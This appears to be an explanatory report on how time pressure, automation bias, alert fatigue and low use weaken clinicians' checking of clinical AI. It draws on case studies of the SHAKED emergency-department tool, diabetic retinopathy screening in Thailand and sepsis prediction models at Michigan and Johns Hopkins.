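# Clinical AI Oversight Under Time Pressure

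## Why checking AI output depends on the clinician's time

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to predict, interpret or write something that clinicians use to care for a patient. Some of its output is wrong, and the usual safeguard is for a doctor, nurse or other clinician to review the output before it affects the patient. This arrangement, known as the clinician in the loop, is one form of oversight. Oversight covers all the ways people detect, correct or stop wrong AI output.

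Reviewing AI output takes time, and clinicians often have little to spare. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter cites a study which found that a primary care doctor would need 27 hours a day to deliver the expected preventive care alone. Regulators in the United States and Europe nevertheless recommend that clinicians approve AI output. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that this recommendation rests on the fragile assumption that people already at the limits of their time and attention can look after patients and also reliably find the errors of complex software. Time pressure, in the strict sense, means having less time for a task than it takes to do carefully. Workload is the amount and difficulty of the work in a given period, and a heavy workload usually brings time pressure.

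### Three kinds of AI and two levels of oversight

Risk-alert software uses a patient's record to calculate the chance that, for example, a patient on a ward is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It notifies a nurse or doctor when the chance passes a threshold, and to check the alert, the clinician has to go through the chart or walk to the bedside. An image reader marks or classifies features in a scan or tissue slide, and the clinician can check its answer against the same image. Clinicians can check software that classifies heart sounds in much the same way, using the recording. A text generator drafts a reply to a patient's message or a note of a consultation, and the facts needed to spot a mistake may not be on the screen. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that a doctor who checks a note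 after the visit relies on memory of what the patient said, which is a particular problem after several similar consultations or when the doctor leaves the check until late in the day. Omissions can also be harder to notice than obvious inventions, because the rest of the note reads well.

AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician as "the final filter" for all of these, but regulation varies. Toro-Tobon notes that radiology software counts as a medical device, while risk scores in emergency departments are often local products and text generators are often general-purpose products, and both are commonly unregulated.

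Clinicians check AI output one patient at a time, while an organisation, usually the hospital or the developer, monitors many outputs together. A radiologist who sees the software miss two cancers in a month cannot tell whether it is faulty or the misses were chance, but a hospital that pools several thousand scans may be able to. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to notice a malfunction than physicians treating patients under time pressure, because monitoring tools can track changes across groups of patients.

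A hospital can judge a text generator by how much clinicians edit its drafts and how long they spend on them, but these measures depend on how carefully the clinicians read. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cautions that few edits may mean that the drafts were accurate or that nobody read them closely. When clinicians are rushed, the data can therefore suggest that the tool performs well even if it doesn't.

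### What the accuracy figures mean for a shift

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is among the patients being assessed.

Schlicker and colleagues told the physicians in their experiment that a heart-sound AI had a sensitivity of 97 percent and a specificity of 89 percent. Suppose a clinic runs software with those figures on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have an abnormal heart sound. The software correctly flags 97 of the 100 and wrongly flags 99 of the other 900 (11 percent). Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is 97 ÷ (97 + 99), or about 49 percent. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had an abnormal sound, the same software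 would produce about 10 correct flags and 109 false ones, and its positive predictive value would drop to about 8 percent.

If a careful check takes three minutes, the second clinic needs close to six hours for its 119 flags, and only half an hour of that goes to patients with an abnormal sound. The clinic may not have that much time. Its review budget is the clinician time available for checking AI output in a given period. With a budget of two hours, it can check 40 flags carefully or spend one minute on every flag. This limit affects the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, which a manufacturer can report without any reviewer present, the catch rate depends on who is reviewing and under what conditions.

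### Automation bias, alert fatigue and vigilance decrement

Psychologists studied these problems in aviation and in process control (running power stations, chemical plants and similar facilities) well before clinical AI existed. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues describe Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed in San Francisco in 2013. The pilots had misconfigured the automatic throttle, relied on it to maintain speed, and did not realise that the aircraft was becoming too slow to fly. The comparison is limited because patients vary more than aircraft do, and because cockpit automation came with explicit failure modes and standardised warnings, while a language model can produce a false sentence that sounds confident.

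Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice against other evidence, or to miss what the automation did not flag. Mosier and colleagues, in a definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, describe people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Two kinds of error follow:

- An error of commission is acting on wrong advice: a doctor prescribes a blood thinner because the machine has misread a normal electrocardiogram as atrial fibrillation.
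- An error of omission is failing to act because no advice appeared: a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact dangerously, and the prescribing software shows no warning.

Studies have found that people accept wrong output from software and miss errors it fails to flag. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary drugs. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct software support cut prescribing errors by 58.8 percent and incorrect support raised them by 86.6 percent. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7 percent more errors than participants who had no software, which shows that people check less once they expect a warning.

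Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians respond less to alerts as the alerts become more numerous, more repetitive or more often irrelevant. For example, a nurse who has dismissed a dozen sepsis alerts for patients recovering normally from surgery might also dismiss the next one, for a patient who has an infection. Better predictions may not prevent this. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) cites research in which clinicians who received more alerts reported more exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate.

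People become less likely to detect rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. A radiologist late in a long session may miss a small tumour that she would have marked in the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the research to Norman Mackworth, who reported in 1948 that detection fell after about half an hour of watching. A break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance reduced or removed the effect. Urging people to be especially attentive did not help. Researchers still dispute whether observers become worse at telling a target from its background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking for a while.

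The effect may also be weaker in clinics than in laboratories. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports a large study in clinical practice where readers chose their own pace and rest breaks. Their overall accuracy rose with time on task, and they raised fewer false alarms. One plausible reason is that they controlled the pace of their work, which clinicians under time pressure cannot do.

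### Two ways for a hurried check to fail

A clinician without time to check AI output properly can ignore it or accept it unchecked. Parasuraman and Riley named these failures disuse and misuse in *Humans and Automation*. Which one occurs depends partly on which takes less effort. An interruptive alert stops the clinician's work until it is answered, and dismissing it is usually the quickest way to resume. The quickest way to deal with a drafted letter is to sign it without checking it.

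AI that reads medical images can put pressure on clinicians either to accept its output or to reject it. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while the AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides the AI by rejecting its output, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she is exposed to liability if the software was right. Modi adds that some organisations monitor overrides, which makes clinicians feel more need to explain themselves when they disagree with the AI than when they follow it.

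Accepting AI suggestions can badly impair expert judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The AI was simulated and its errors were frequent, so these figures don't estimate accuracy in a working clinic, but they show that expertise gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions.

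Time pressure can either increase or reduce people's reliance on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites one experiment that found each effect. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, list workload, task complexity and time constraint among the factors that influence the bias. The reasoning is that a person with less attention to spare relies more on the machine. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found the bias even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the advice was hard to verify. The evidence best fits the modest claim that time pressure weakens the check, and that whether clinicians then rely on the AI too much or too little depends on the task and the design.

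Counting clinicians' responses will not reveal whether they checked the AI's flags. At a positive predictive value of 8 percent, a clinician who overrides 92 percent of flags may have judged every flag correctly or looked at none.

### Pilot conditions and ordinary shifts

Hospitals usually try clinical AI in a pilot before they rely on it. Conditions in the pilot typically differ from those on an ordinary shift in at least seven ways.

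| | Pilot conditions | Ordinary shift |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Volunteers with fresh training | Everyone on the rota, including temporary staff |
| Patient volume | Low or capped | Whoever arrives |
| Interruptions | Few | Calls, colleagues and other alerts |
| Staffing | Full | Gaps at night, at weekends and during sickness |
| Support | A project team at hand | A help desk, or nobody |
| Novelty | Users are curious and still wary | The output is familiar and has mostly been right |
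| Duration | Selected sessions over some weeks | Whole shifts, for years |

These differences probably make checking look more effective than it is, though the case for this rests mainly on research on attention and simple arithmetic, not on trials that ran the same tool in both settings. Volunteers are likely to care whether the tool works, and they remember what the trainer told them about its faults, so their catch rate is a poor guide to a reluctant colleague's. Higher volume also leaves less time to review each output. A clinician with a spare hour can spend six minutes on each of ten outputs, but only ninety seconds on each of forty.

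Interruptions matter because checking competes with other work. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. In the prescribing experiment, however, interruptions had no clear effect on the bias. Full staffing gives a reviewer someone to consult and someone to take the next patient, but when staff are short, the check waits or one person does it alone. Less visibly, a project team may make the result look better than it is by fixing errors before any clinician has to catch them.

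People are more careful with a tool when it is new. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes users as least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once, and their shift is ending. A short pilot may include none of these conditions. Familiarity could also help, since clinicians who know where a tool tends to go wrong can check it faster, and a pilot would then understate how quickly experienced users work. Longer use also brings fatigue and habit, which a few sessions can hardly reproduce.

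Studies of oversight often don't put participants under realistic time pressure. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), experts looked for an AI's errors while grading tests, with no direct time pressure, and the paper notes that real oversight runs over longer periods and repeated sessions. Schlicker and colleagues gave their physicians a quiet room, headphones and unlimited replays, but expect fatigue, competing demands and time pressure to make the task harder in practice.

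### The argument that vigilance is a weak safeguard

In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, a short commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that a safety plan that depends on people's watchfulness is unreliable because people are prone to err. They criticise the heavy reliance on human oversight to keep AI safe and propose ways to design systems that make human vigilance more effective.

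Mackworth's result supports them on one important point, because the easiest remedy, telling people to pay attention, failed in his laboratory. Preston and colleagues likewise conclude from research across industries that neither training nor accountability looks like a workable answer to automation bias. Accountability also raises a question of fairness. In the Health Populi interview, Wachter recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to blame a physician for trusting software that was right the last twenty times and then failed.

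Review still has some value. Preston and colleagues accept that clinicians will often catch errors, and deny only that this makes the check dependable. The harder disagreement is over the clinician's future role. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price warns that rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially in poorly funded settings. He wants clinicians to have clear and limited duties for now, and wants medical AI that can eventually work without constant supervision. Ong and colleagues would keep the clinician in charge, and would maintain the necessary skill through regular practice without AI and simulations in which the AI fails. Their proposal also requires clinicians' time, which a hospital would have to provide outside the shift or take from patient care.

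## An emergency department where doctors stopped opening the AI

For four weeks, doctors in one emergency unit at Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa, Israel, could open a clinical AI called SHAKED for advice on their patients. They opened it less as the weeks passed and less later in their shifts, although expert reviewers judged almost all the advice in their sample to be appropriate. Using the tool was optional, so a doctor who was short of time could leave it closed.

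### What SHAKED shows and who checks it

SHAKED is a decision support system built on several large language models, the type of AI that generates text. Shahar Shelly, who directs the hospital's neurology department, started the project and led its development. According to Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026), the software combines a patient's medical history with laboratory results as they arrive, compares the case with similar ones, and suggests diagnoses and treatments. It also recommends which patients need a scan and who should be scanned first. Doctors can ask questions about a patient's file in a chat window instead of searching through dozens of earlier visits, and they receive alerts on their computers about patients who may soon deteriorate. This description dates from July 2026 and may include functions that doctors didn't have during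 the evaluation.

Doctors review every recommendation and remain responsible for the decision. In the trial registration, as Syfrah (2025) reproduces it, the physician sees the model's recommendations before the final decision, which rests with the treating physician and a senior attending. An earlier version of the registration, in MedPath's *Artificial Intelligence as a Decision Making Tool in Neurology*, describes a more laborious process in which a medical student uploads each patient's details by hand and a senior physician must approve any decision based on the recommendation.

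If it took two minutes to open SHAKED, read its advice and compare that advice with the patient's condition, a doctor who saw 20 patients in a shift would spend 40 minutes doing this.

The same hospital had already obtained good results from an earlier neurology tool, in a test where doctors did not have to make time to use it. Gorenshtein, Fistel and colleagues (2025), in *AI Based Clinical Decision-Making Tool for Neurologists in the Emergency Department*, ran it on the records of past patients. In 250 test cases it predicted who had been admitted with an area under the curve of 0.88, meaning it would score a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen discharged patient 88 percent of the time. Three senior neurologists also reviewed 100 of the cases and agreed only slightly with each other on whom to admit (a kappa of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance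 would produce). Because the test used old records, it could not show whether busy doctors would look at the tool's predictions.

### The comparison of two units

*Nature Medicine* published the evaluation of SHAKED in August 2026, and *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units over four weeks. Doctors in one unit had access to SHAKED, while doctors in the other worked as usual. Yesil describes the study as a stage 1 trial under DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early live evaluations of AI decision support. The study is registered as observational, meaning that the researchers did not assign patients to the units at random, so differences in patients or staff could hide an effect of the software or be mistaken for one.

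Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate. With a sample of that size, the true share of inappropriate outputs could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5 percent. One inappropriate output is also far too few to estimate how often doctors would notice such outputs.

The researchers detected no adverse events, which is reassuring, but the study was too small to rule out rare harm. Even if all 1,138 patients had been in the unit with SHAKED, finding no events would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 380. But only some of the patients were in that unit, and doctors opened the software for only some of those.

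Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units (P = 0.99). Consultation cycle time was 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.077). A rough 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from that P value, runs from about 20 minutes shorter to about one minute longer. The result is therefore consistent with either a useful reduction in consultation time or no reduction.

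The developers make larger claims. According to Technion UK, they say SHAKED has cut the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist consultation by 25 minutes. Those figures also cover the children's emergency department, and possibly a later version of the software, so they don't directly contradict the evaluation. But the article mentions no comparison group, and waiting times can change for many reasons over six months. The two-unit study is better evidence, even though it wasn't randomised.

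Low use could explain part of the null result. If SHAKED saved 20 minutes each time a doctor opened it, and doctors opened it for 30 percent of patients, the unit's average time per patient would fall by only six minutes, which a study of this size could easily miss. The patient-flow results therefore show the effect of making the tool available, and are a poor measure of what it would do for a doctor who always used it.

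### The fall over four weeks and the fall within a shift

Clinician adoption fell from 68 percent to 30 percent over the study. The planned measure of use in the earlier registration was the share of eligible patient encounters in which staff used the model, and the calculations below assume that the percentages refer to this share.

Separately, each additional hour on shift multiplied the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 0.72 (95 percent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At 68 percent use, the odds are 0.68 ÷ 0.32, or about 2.13. An hour later they are 2.13 × 0.72, or 1.53, which corresponds to 60 percent use, so at this level a 28 percent fall in the odds is a smaller fall in use.

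The effect compounds with each hour. If use began a shift at 68 percent, the odds after four hours would be 2.13 × 0.72⁴, or 0.57, which corresponds to about 36 percent use. After eight hours, use would be about 13 percent, with a range of 4 to 32 percent based on the confidence interval, so the direction of the change is much more certain than the exact level.

This is only an illustration, because 68 percent was the rate at the start of the study for doctors at every stage of their shifts, not just the first hour. A more realistic calculation treats 68 percent as the average over a whole shift. If the shift lasts eight hours and patients arrive evenly, use would have to start at about 90 percent and end at about 39 percent. The table also applies this method to the 30 percent rate at the end of the study.

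| Hours on shift | Use if the shift starts at 68% | Use if the shift averages 68% | Use if the shift averages 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 90% | 59% |
| 2 | 52% | 82% | 43% |
| 4 | 36% | 70% | 28% |
| 6 | 23% | 55% | 17% |
| 8 | 13% | 39% | 9% |

All three columns assume that each hour has the same proportional effect on the odds. On that assumption, in the last days of the study, doctors still opened SHAKED for more than half of their patients at the start of a shift, but for fewer than one in ten at the end. A hospital that looked only at the average would miss this difference.

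Tiredness within a shift can't by itself explain why use fell from week to week, although Yesil writes that fatigue during shifts "directly drove this disengagement". Every week includes the early and late hours of many shifts, so if doctors tired in the same way each day and nothing else changed, the weekly average would stay level. Something else must have changed over the month, and its effect was large, since the drop from 68 to 30 percent matches the drop over about five extra hours on shift.

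### Testing the explanations

Fatigue is a plausible reason for the fall in use within shifts, but the department may also fill up as a shift goes on, and a doctor late in a shift may be waiting for test results on several patients while preparing to hand over others. Yesil mentions both fatigue and crowding but reports no measurement of either, and the number of hours worked can't separate their effects. Night shifts could help separate them, because a department often empties towards morning while its doctors become more tired. Fatigue would be the better explanation if use kept falling as patients left, and crowding would be if use recovered.

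Lost novelty fits the other pattern, the decline over the weeks. Doctors may open a new tool out of curiosity and stop once they know what it does. These doctors may also have concluded that the tool rarely helped. The earlier neurology tool shows how advice can be appropriate and still tell a doctor nothing new. It agreed with the three senior neurologists in all 18 cases where they were unanimous on whether to admit. This is good evidence of accuracy, but a neurologist had the least need of a second opinion in those cases.

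The study can't show whether doctors stopped opening the tool because the novelty wore off or because they saw little benefit in it. All its data on use come from one unit over one month, and doctors in the second unit didn't have the tool. Changes in the rota or in support from the project team could also have contributed. Giving doctors access on different dates would show whether use depends on how long each person has had the tool, and asking them why they didn't open it would show whether they found it unhelpful.

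Doctors used SHAKED more in radiology consultations, where the odds of use were 2.98 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.58 to 5.63). If they used it in 30 percent of other consultations, this would mean about 56 percent use in radiology consultations. The increase is enough to offset the effect of roughly three hours on shift. Yesil interprets this as doctors saving the tool for complex decisions where it helped most. This is reasonable, since deciding who needs a scan and how urgently is one of SHAKED's main functions. But waiting may also explain the increase. Shelly says that patients can wait several hours for imaging, and a doctor who can do little until the scan is ready may have time to read the advice.

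The results best support the explanation that doctors make the effort to open SHAKED when they expect it to help more than other uses of their time. Each minute becomes more valuable as work accumulates, and doctors expect less help if the advice has seldom changed a decision. This would account for both declines and for the exception in radiology, but the study did not test it directly.

The evaluation was also short, at four weeks, and the people who built the tool worked in the same hospital. A one-week pilot would have recorded use close to 68 percent and might have encouraged the hospital to plan on that figure. Use was still falling when the evaluation ended, so the results don't show whether it would have settled at 30 percent or continued towards zero.

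### What disuse does to a safety benefit

A tool that a doctor must open can prevent an error only if the doctor opens it, it displays the right information, and the doctor acts on it. Its expected benefit therefore depends on the probabilities of all three steps multiplied together. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition that the doctor would miss, and that SHAKED, when opened, would always reveal it and the doctor would always respond. At 68 percent use, the tool would prevent about seven of the ten misses. At 30 percent it would prevent three, and at the 9 percent estimated for the end of a late-study shift, about one. More accurate advice would not prevent the remaining misses, because the doctor would not have opened the tool.

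This calculation assumes that doctors are equally likely to open the tool for every patient. If they open it when they are unsure, they will use it in more of the difficult cases than the average suggests. However, some of the worst errors occur when a doctor is confident and wrong, and so has little reason to open the tool.

In one success the hospital describes, a young woman arrived with paralysis on one side of her face, and the team prepared to treat her for a suspected stroke. SHAKED alerted them that she had undergone a complex dental procedure two weeks earlier, and a specialist then diagnosed acute gum inflammation. Neither she nor her doctor had made the connection. The alert reached the team without anyone having to suspect a dental problem, whereas an optional panel would not have helped if it had stayed closed. The developers chose this favourable example, and Technion UK does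 not report how many alerts were wrong or useless.

The loss is worse because doctors open the tool least when they are tired or rushed, which is when they are probably more likely to overlook something. In the hospital's records, Gorenshtein and colleagues found that 36 percent of admitted neurology patients had their consultation on a night shift, compared with 18.7 percent of those sent home. They suggest that doctors tend to admit more patients at night. Sicker patients may also arrive at night, but if doctors' judgement does change, a tool they use mainly early in a shift won't address part of the problem.

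Disuse also prevents automation bias, because doctors can't follow a wrong suggestion they never see. Patients receive the care the department would have given without the tool. Disuse becomes dangerous when the hospital relies on the tool, for instance by reducing senior review because SHAKED is supposed to catch unusual cases. The hospital would then have replaced a working safeguard with one that doctors don't open late in the shift.

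Hospitals could avoid the problem by using a tool that doctors don't have to open, as a Kenyan clinic network has done, or by using interruptive alerts, which would put doctors at risk of alert fatigue. Making SHAKED compulsory would make doctors open it more often, but a doctor with no time to read the advice could close it again.

Shelly has a different concern, that doctors who rely on such systems for years will lose the ability to decide for themselves. At a conference covered by the Israeli news site ynet in October 2026, he proposed leaving gaps in the AI's reasoning so that the doctor has to supply a logical step before reaching a conclusion. This resembles cognitive forcing, a design that makes users think before accepting an answer. It might preserve skill and reduce uncritical agreement, but it would also make the tool more demanding to use. In the evaluation, doctors were already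 avoiding the tool when they had the least time and energy, so this design would need testing late in a shift as well as at the start.

### An earlier case in Thai eye clinics

Google had encountered a similar gap between a tool's accuracy and its use in clinics several years earlier. Its software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. On stored photographs, deep learning had missed fewer cases than human graders, with slightly more false alarms. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues then observed work in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses. Beede was a user experience researcher at Google, so the company was studying its own product.

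Before the AI arrived, a nurse assessed each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Beede and colleagues report that nurses varied in how well they could judge the images. The software was meant to give a quick and consistent answer, but it needed a good photograph and a working internet connection. Some nurses took photographs in rooms they could not darken properly, and the system rejected images too poor to grade. Slow connections delayed uploads while patients waited. During busy screening sessions, the nurses had to retake photographs, explain the delays and arrange referrals for people whose images the software would not assess.

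Rejecting a poor image is a sensible precaution because a guess could miss disease. But it shifts work to the nurse, and accuracy figures based on gradable photographs don't include that work. Unlike the doctors in Haifa, the Thai nurses could not leave the software closed, because it was a step in the screening procedure. The lack of time showed up as delays and repeated work rather than disuse.

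Google has since expanded the programme, announcing a partnership with three companies, Forus Health, AuroLab and Perceptra, which aim to provide 6 million AI-supported screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. This target leaves largely open how the clinics will find the staff time. Researchers have also begun to check the software after its introduction. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied its performance at Aravind Eye Hospital using a sample of about 1 percent of the retinal photographs.

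A mobile service in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, tested the software on First Nations patients. ReachMD's *Advancements in Diabetic Eye Disease Screening* (2025) reports that it detected every case that needed referral, with a specificity of nearly 95 percent. The result is encouraging because the test took place in a working service outside a hospital. A screening programme would also need to know how many photographs the software rejected and how long staff spent on each patient before it could judge whether the problems in the Thai clinics have been solved.

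## Sepsis alerts in three American health systems

Unlike SHAKED, which the doctors in Haifa could ignore by leaving it closed, sepsis software in American hospitals usually runs in the background. It scores patients and sends an alert when a score passes a threshold. Speed matters because sepsis can kill quickly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in mortality.

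Three health systems have presented sepsis predictions to staff in different ways. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, sent alerts to the staff caring for the patient. Johns Hopkins asked a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. Duke gave the predictions to a separate team of nurses, who phoned the treating doctor.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems makes one of the most widely used electronic health records in the United States, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis model it released in 2018. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those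 stays, or 6.6 percent.

The model's area under the curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported and the 0.5 expected by chance. At a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged patients in 6,971 stays (18 percent) but caught only 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33 percent.

Doctors were already treating most of those 843 patients. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to evaluate about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment an alert might have sped up. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60 percent of the patients the model missed still received timely antibiotics.

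Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between the two accuracy figures to how Epic built the model. He explains in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes alone and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model thus learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. An alert that arrives after treatment has begun takes staff time and gives them little new information. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median lead time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

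Epic disputed the Michigan findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also pointed out that the model could have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The argument about thresholds is reasonable, since the right one depends on who receives the alerts. But the researchers' threshold already missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and a higher one would have missed more.

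### From accuracy to alerts per shift

Specificity at Michigan was 83 percent, so the model wrongly flagged 17 percent of patients without sepsis. For 1,000 hospital stays, its positive predictive value works out as follows:

1. Sepsis occurs in 6.6 percent of stays, so 66 patients have it and 934 do not.
2. The model flags 33 percent of the 66, which gives 22 correct flags.
3. It also flags 17 percent of the 934, which gives 159 false ones.
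4. The positive predictive value is 22 ÷ (22 + 159), or about 12 percent.

One flagged patient in eight therefore has sepsis at some point during the stay. Singh also reports that staff would need to evaluate eight patients to find one case if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation reports 15 for this rule, but the study's counts give eight (6,971 ÷ 843 = 8.3). If staff instead reassessed patients every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need to evaluate 109 patients to find one case. The model's predictions are the same under both rules, but the second requires repeated checks and counts an alert as correct only if sepsis occurs within four hours.

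To estimate the work per shift, a hospital also needs to know how often alerts fire. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) used the same threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The share of inpatients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 percent shortly before each health system's first Covid-19 case to 21 percent after three weeks of the pandemic.

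The table applies these rates to a 12-hour shift. The patient numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that alerts arrive evenly over 24 hours and that 12 percent are correct.

| Who receives the alerts | Patients covered | Alerts per shift at 9% | Correct alerts per shift at 9% | Alerts per shift at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward nurse | 5 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Day doctor | 15 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
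| Night doctor | 60 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Nurse monitoring a whole hospital | 400 | 18 | 2.2 | 42 |

A ward nurse would receive an alert about once in every four or five shifts and a correct one about once in 37, or every three months if she works three shifts a week. The sepsis alerts alone would take little of her time, but she would have few chances to learn that they can be right. She would also receive monitor alarms, drug warnings and other reminders. The alerts would be a more immediate problem for the night doctor. At ten minutes per evaluation, they would take 27 minutes of an ordinary shift and just over an hour at the pandemic rate.

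These figures are probably optimistic. The 12 percent applies to patients flagged at any time in their stay, and a system that repeats alerts within the day would produce more alerts than the table shows.

Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses reported receiving too many. Across the 24 hospitals, the number of patients had fallen by 35 percent while daily alerts had risen by 43 percent. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been justified. Even so, there were too many to manage, and the nurses' complaints led the hospital to pause them, which no nurse could have achieved by checking individual patients more carefully.

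### What the second version changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first version used a fixed formula that included whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so it partly detected what the doctor already suspected. The new one combines many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Epic also trained it on a standard clinical definition of sepsis, based on suspected infection and organ failure.

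Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the updated model in 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the old version at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was between 13 and 26 percent.

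At Michigan, 4.1 percent of encounters involved sepsis after exclusions, and specificity was again 83 percent. Per 1,000 patients, the new version would correctly flag about 25 of the 41 with sepsis and wrongly flag about 163 others. The old version correctly flagged 22 of 66 and wrongly flagged 159 others. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. It suggests that the software now finds a much larger share of cases but does not reduce the work of checking false alerts.

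Staff would have to deal with four to eight alerts for each patient who developed sepsis at some point in the stay, but 21 to 35 for each one who developed it within 12 hours. Alerts were most frequent just after admission, so the averages in the table understate the load on staff who admit patients. In a simulation, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the total but did not make the remaining alerts accurate. A separate evaluation of the second version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), found a positive predictive value of 14.5 percent, or about six false alerts for each correct one.

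The results may also overstate the model's performance. It was already sending live alerts during the study, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. The model also cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this excluded 30 percent of the encounters with sepsis.

In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, used the second.

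### Johns Hopkins and the request for an answer

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). When it flags a patient, a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant evaluates the alert in the electronic record and confirms or dismisses the suspicion of sepsis. The software also helps staff manage the treatment that follows.

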